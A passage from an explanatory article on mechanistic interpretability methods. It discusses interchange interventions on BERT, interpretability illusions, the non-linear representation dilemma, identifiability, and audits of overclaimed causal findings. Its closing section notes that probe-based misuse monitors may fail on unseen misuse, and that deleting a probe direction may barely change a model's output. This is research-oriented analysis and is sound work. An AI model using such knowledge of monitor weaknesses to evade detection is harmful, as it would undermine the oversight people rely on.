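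The researchers asked whether BERT did well because it had learned something like the tree. For each step of the algorithm, such as working out how the two object phrases relate, they looked for a place in the network that held the result. To test a place, they took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network had labelled correctly and copied the activations there from one pair to another, in all million combinations. They then searched for the largest set of pairs in which every copy between its members gave the output that the algorithm predicted.

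For nearly every step, BERT had such a set containing a substantial share of the 1,000 pairs. The LSTM's sets were much smaller. For the object phrases, the best place was in BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective in the first sentence. Probes found the relation between these phrases at nearly every place the researchers tried, but the interventions worked at only a few.

This is good evidence that some places in the network matter and others don't. It is weaker evidence that BERT follows the tree, because the researchers tested the tree's steps one at a time. They also chose the best place and the largest agreeing set after seeing the results, which makes the match look better than it would on a random sample. Each set had to include at least one copy that should change the label, but the others could be copies that should change nothing, and even an unused part of the network would pass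 those tests.

### How an intervention can mislead

Copied activations come from a real run, but their combination with the rest of the network may be off-distribution. This does not happen in the addition network, because a sum of 9 with z = 3 is what it would compute for (4, 5, 3). In a language model processing "The keys to the cabinet are", information about whether the subject is plural may sit in many places, and changing it in one of them could produce a state that no sentence would. Deleting 264 directions, as Elazar and colleagues did for the 12 parts of speech, could easily do the same.

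An edit can also work through a pathway that is normally idle. Consider a network with three hidden neurons and a feature f that is either 1 or -1:

- h₁ = f, but later layers ignore it.
- h₂ = 0 for every input, although later layers would respond if it changed.
- h₃ = f, and later layers use it.

The output is h₃ + 2h₂. In ordinary runs h₂ is 0 and h₃ equals f, so the network relies on h₃ alone and outputs f. When f is -1, the neurons hold (-1, 0, -1). If we copy the sum h₁ + h₂ from a run in which f is 1, and keep h₃ and the difference h₁ - h₂ as they were, the neurons become (0, 1, -1) and the output changes from -1 to 1. This wrongly suggests that the network stores f in the sum. The reverse test is misleading in the same way. If we copy everything except the sum, the neurons become (0, -1, 1) and the output stays at -1.

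Makelov and colleagues warned of such "interpretability illusions" in 2024. The edit does control the output, but it is a mistake to conclude that the network ordinarily produces its output this way. In this example, a researcher could find the mistake by checking whether h₂ is ever nonzero on real inputs.

A more general difficulty is that the conversion between neurons and variables can perform computation that the researcher credits to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this conversion can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. Roughly, if each input produces a different hidden state, a flexible enough conversion can identify the input, carry out the algorithm's steps itself and store the results. After a swap, it can produce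 a hidden state that leads to the required output, provided one exists.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". These models cannot do the task, but with non-linear conversions their interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with probes, and intervening on the network did not remove it.

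The usual reply is to allow only linear conversions, for which Sutter and colleagues' result does not hold. But there is evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear conversion could miss those. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a conversion may be. They found that simpler conversions could achieve a perfect match as training went on, so comparing the trained network with an untrained one is informative. If the same kind of conversion works equally well on a network with random weights, its success on the trained network is no evidence about what that network learned.

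### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even with linear conversions, more than one algorithm can pass. Suppose the addition network keeps x, y and z in three separate neurons and adds them all in one step. A researcher who describes the hidden layer by x + y, x - y and z can copy x + y between runs, and the output will always be what "add x and y first" predicts. Another researcher who uses y + z, y - z and x will find perfect support for "add y and z first", although the network follows neither algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who make the general point that many algorithms can match the same network.

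In causal inference, a quantity is identifiable if every explanation that fits the available evidence gives it the same value. For the addition network, the effect of raising x by 1 is identifiable, but the order of addition is not. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, what researchers can identify about a network depends on which interventions they try and what they assume.

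The same question arises for sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. Anyone claiming that the features are the network's true basic units would at least have to explain why the list of features depends on the autoencoder's size.

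One reply is that people rarely need a unique explanation. Either order of addition correctly predicts the output for every input, so someone who only wants to predict outputs can use whichever is simpler. The difference matters to someone who plans to edit one step and expects the others to stay the same.

### Two audits of causal claims

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often papers on how language models work internally claim more than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each claim and its method on Pearl's three levels. Probing counts as association, the first level, and activation patching (replacing activations and rerunning the network) counts as intervention, the second. Claims worded with "predicts" are at the first level, those with "causally affects" are at the second, and those with "encodes" or "the circuit" are at the third. There is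 a gap between claim and method when the claim is on a higher level.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 first rated the claims under human oversight. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, then rated the same claims from fixed instructions. People checked 43 of the claims and found that 84 per cent needed no correction.

In the first set, 53.5 per cent of the claims had a gap. Most gaps were one level, typically an activation-patching result described with a word such as "encodes". Gaps were as common in the body of papers as in abstracts, so lack of space does not explain them. Agreement between the seven raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the claim, which was below the target of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance.

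| Rater | Claims with a gap (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4 |
| Mistral Large | 65.6 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that between 47 and 54 per cent of claims are worded too strongly, depending on how one treats conventional phrases. The differences between raters suggest a much wider range. Even with the same model as rater, the figure was 53.5 per cent under one procedure and 41.9 per cent under the other.

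The ratings also depend heavily on what "encodes" means. The raters' instructions put the word on the third level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A probing paper that uses the word therefore has the largest possible gap under the instructions and none under the checklist. Joshi and colleagues say that the word is often meant loosely, and that their figure measures how readers could misunderstand papers, not whether the findings are wrong.

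Their third level may also be too strict. They hold that activation patching cannot support a counterfactual about a particular prompt without a structural model of the hidden factors. But a network's own equations are such a model, and they have no background terms to infer. Rerunning a prompt with one activation replaced therefore gives exactly the output the network would have produced with that activation. The objection is sound for claims about concepts, such as what a model would have answered if it had interpreted the speaker as joking, because nobody knows the equations that connect those concepts.

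Lin and Liu examined whether papers state the assumptions under which their evidence supports a causal claim. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the edit does not activate a pathway that would otherwise be inactive. They chose ten papers covering circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and one person rated them all. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five cited a measure of success, such as how much an edit changed the output, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true.

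Lin and Liu then had two people rate 30 papers, and again found no section on assumptions. This result adds little, because the raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. The raters also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Either 19 or 26 of the papers offered a measure of success in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the raters' disagreements.

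The ten papers are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu acknowledge this and base their case on the argument that a causal claim is incomplete without its assumptions. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, number its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed. They expect some to object that this would become a formality, and suggest that reviewers look for real tests. For the three-neuron network, it would be useful to state the assumption "h₂ varies on ordinary inputs", because a reader could check it and find that it is false.

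### Is a useful proxy enough?

According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should instead take a pragmatic approach, picking a measurable task whose solution would help with their ultimate goal and judging methods by how well they do on it. If adding a direction to a model's activations reliably makes it refuse harmful requests, it may not matter whether that direction is *the* variable for refusal. This approach also avoids rewarding methods for scores that may have little to do with practical use, such as how well an autoencoder rebuilds activations.

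Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They point to probes on sparse autoencoder features that stopped working when the data changed. They think researchers could have predicted this failure if they had known which features the evidence identifies.

That may be too optimistic, because proofs of identifiability depend on assumptions, and checking these on a large language model can be as hard as trying the method on new data. The pragmatic approach can include tests on new data, but it is weakest where nobody can run them in advance, for instance when a monitor has to catch a kind of misuse that has not happened yet.

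A company that uses a probe only to flag suspicious requests needs only an association, like the insurer in the pneumonia example, as long as the requests resemble those in its tests. An engineer who deletes the probe's direction to stop the model from helping with those requests is intervening, and the output may hardly change.
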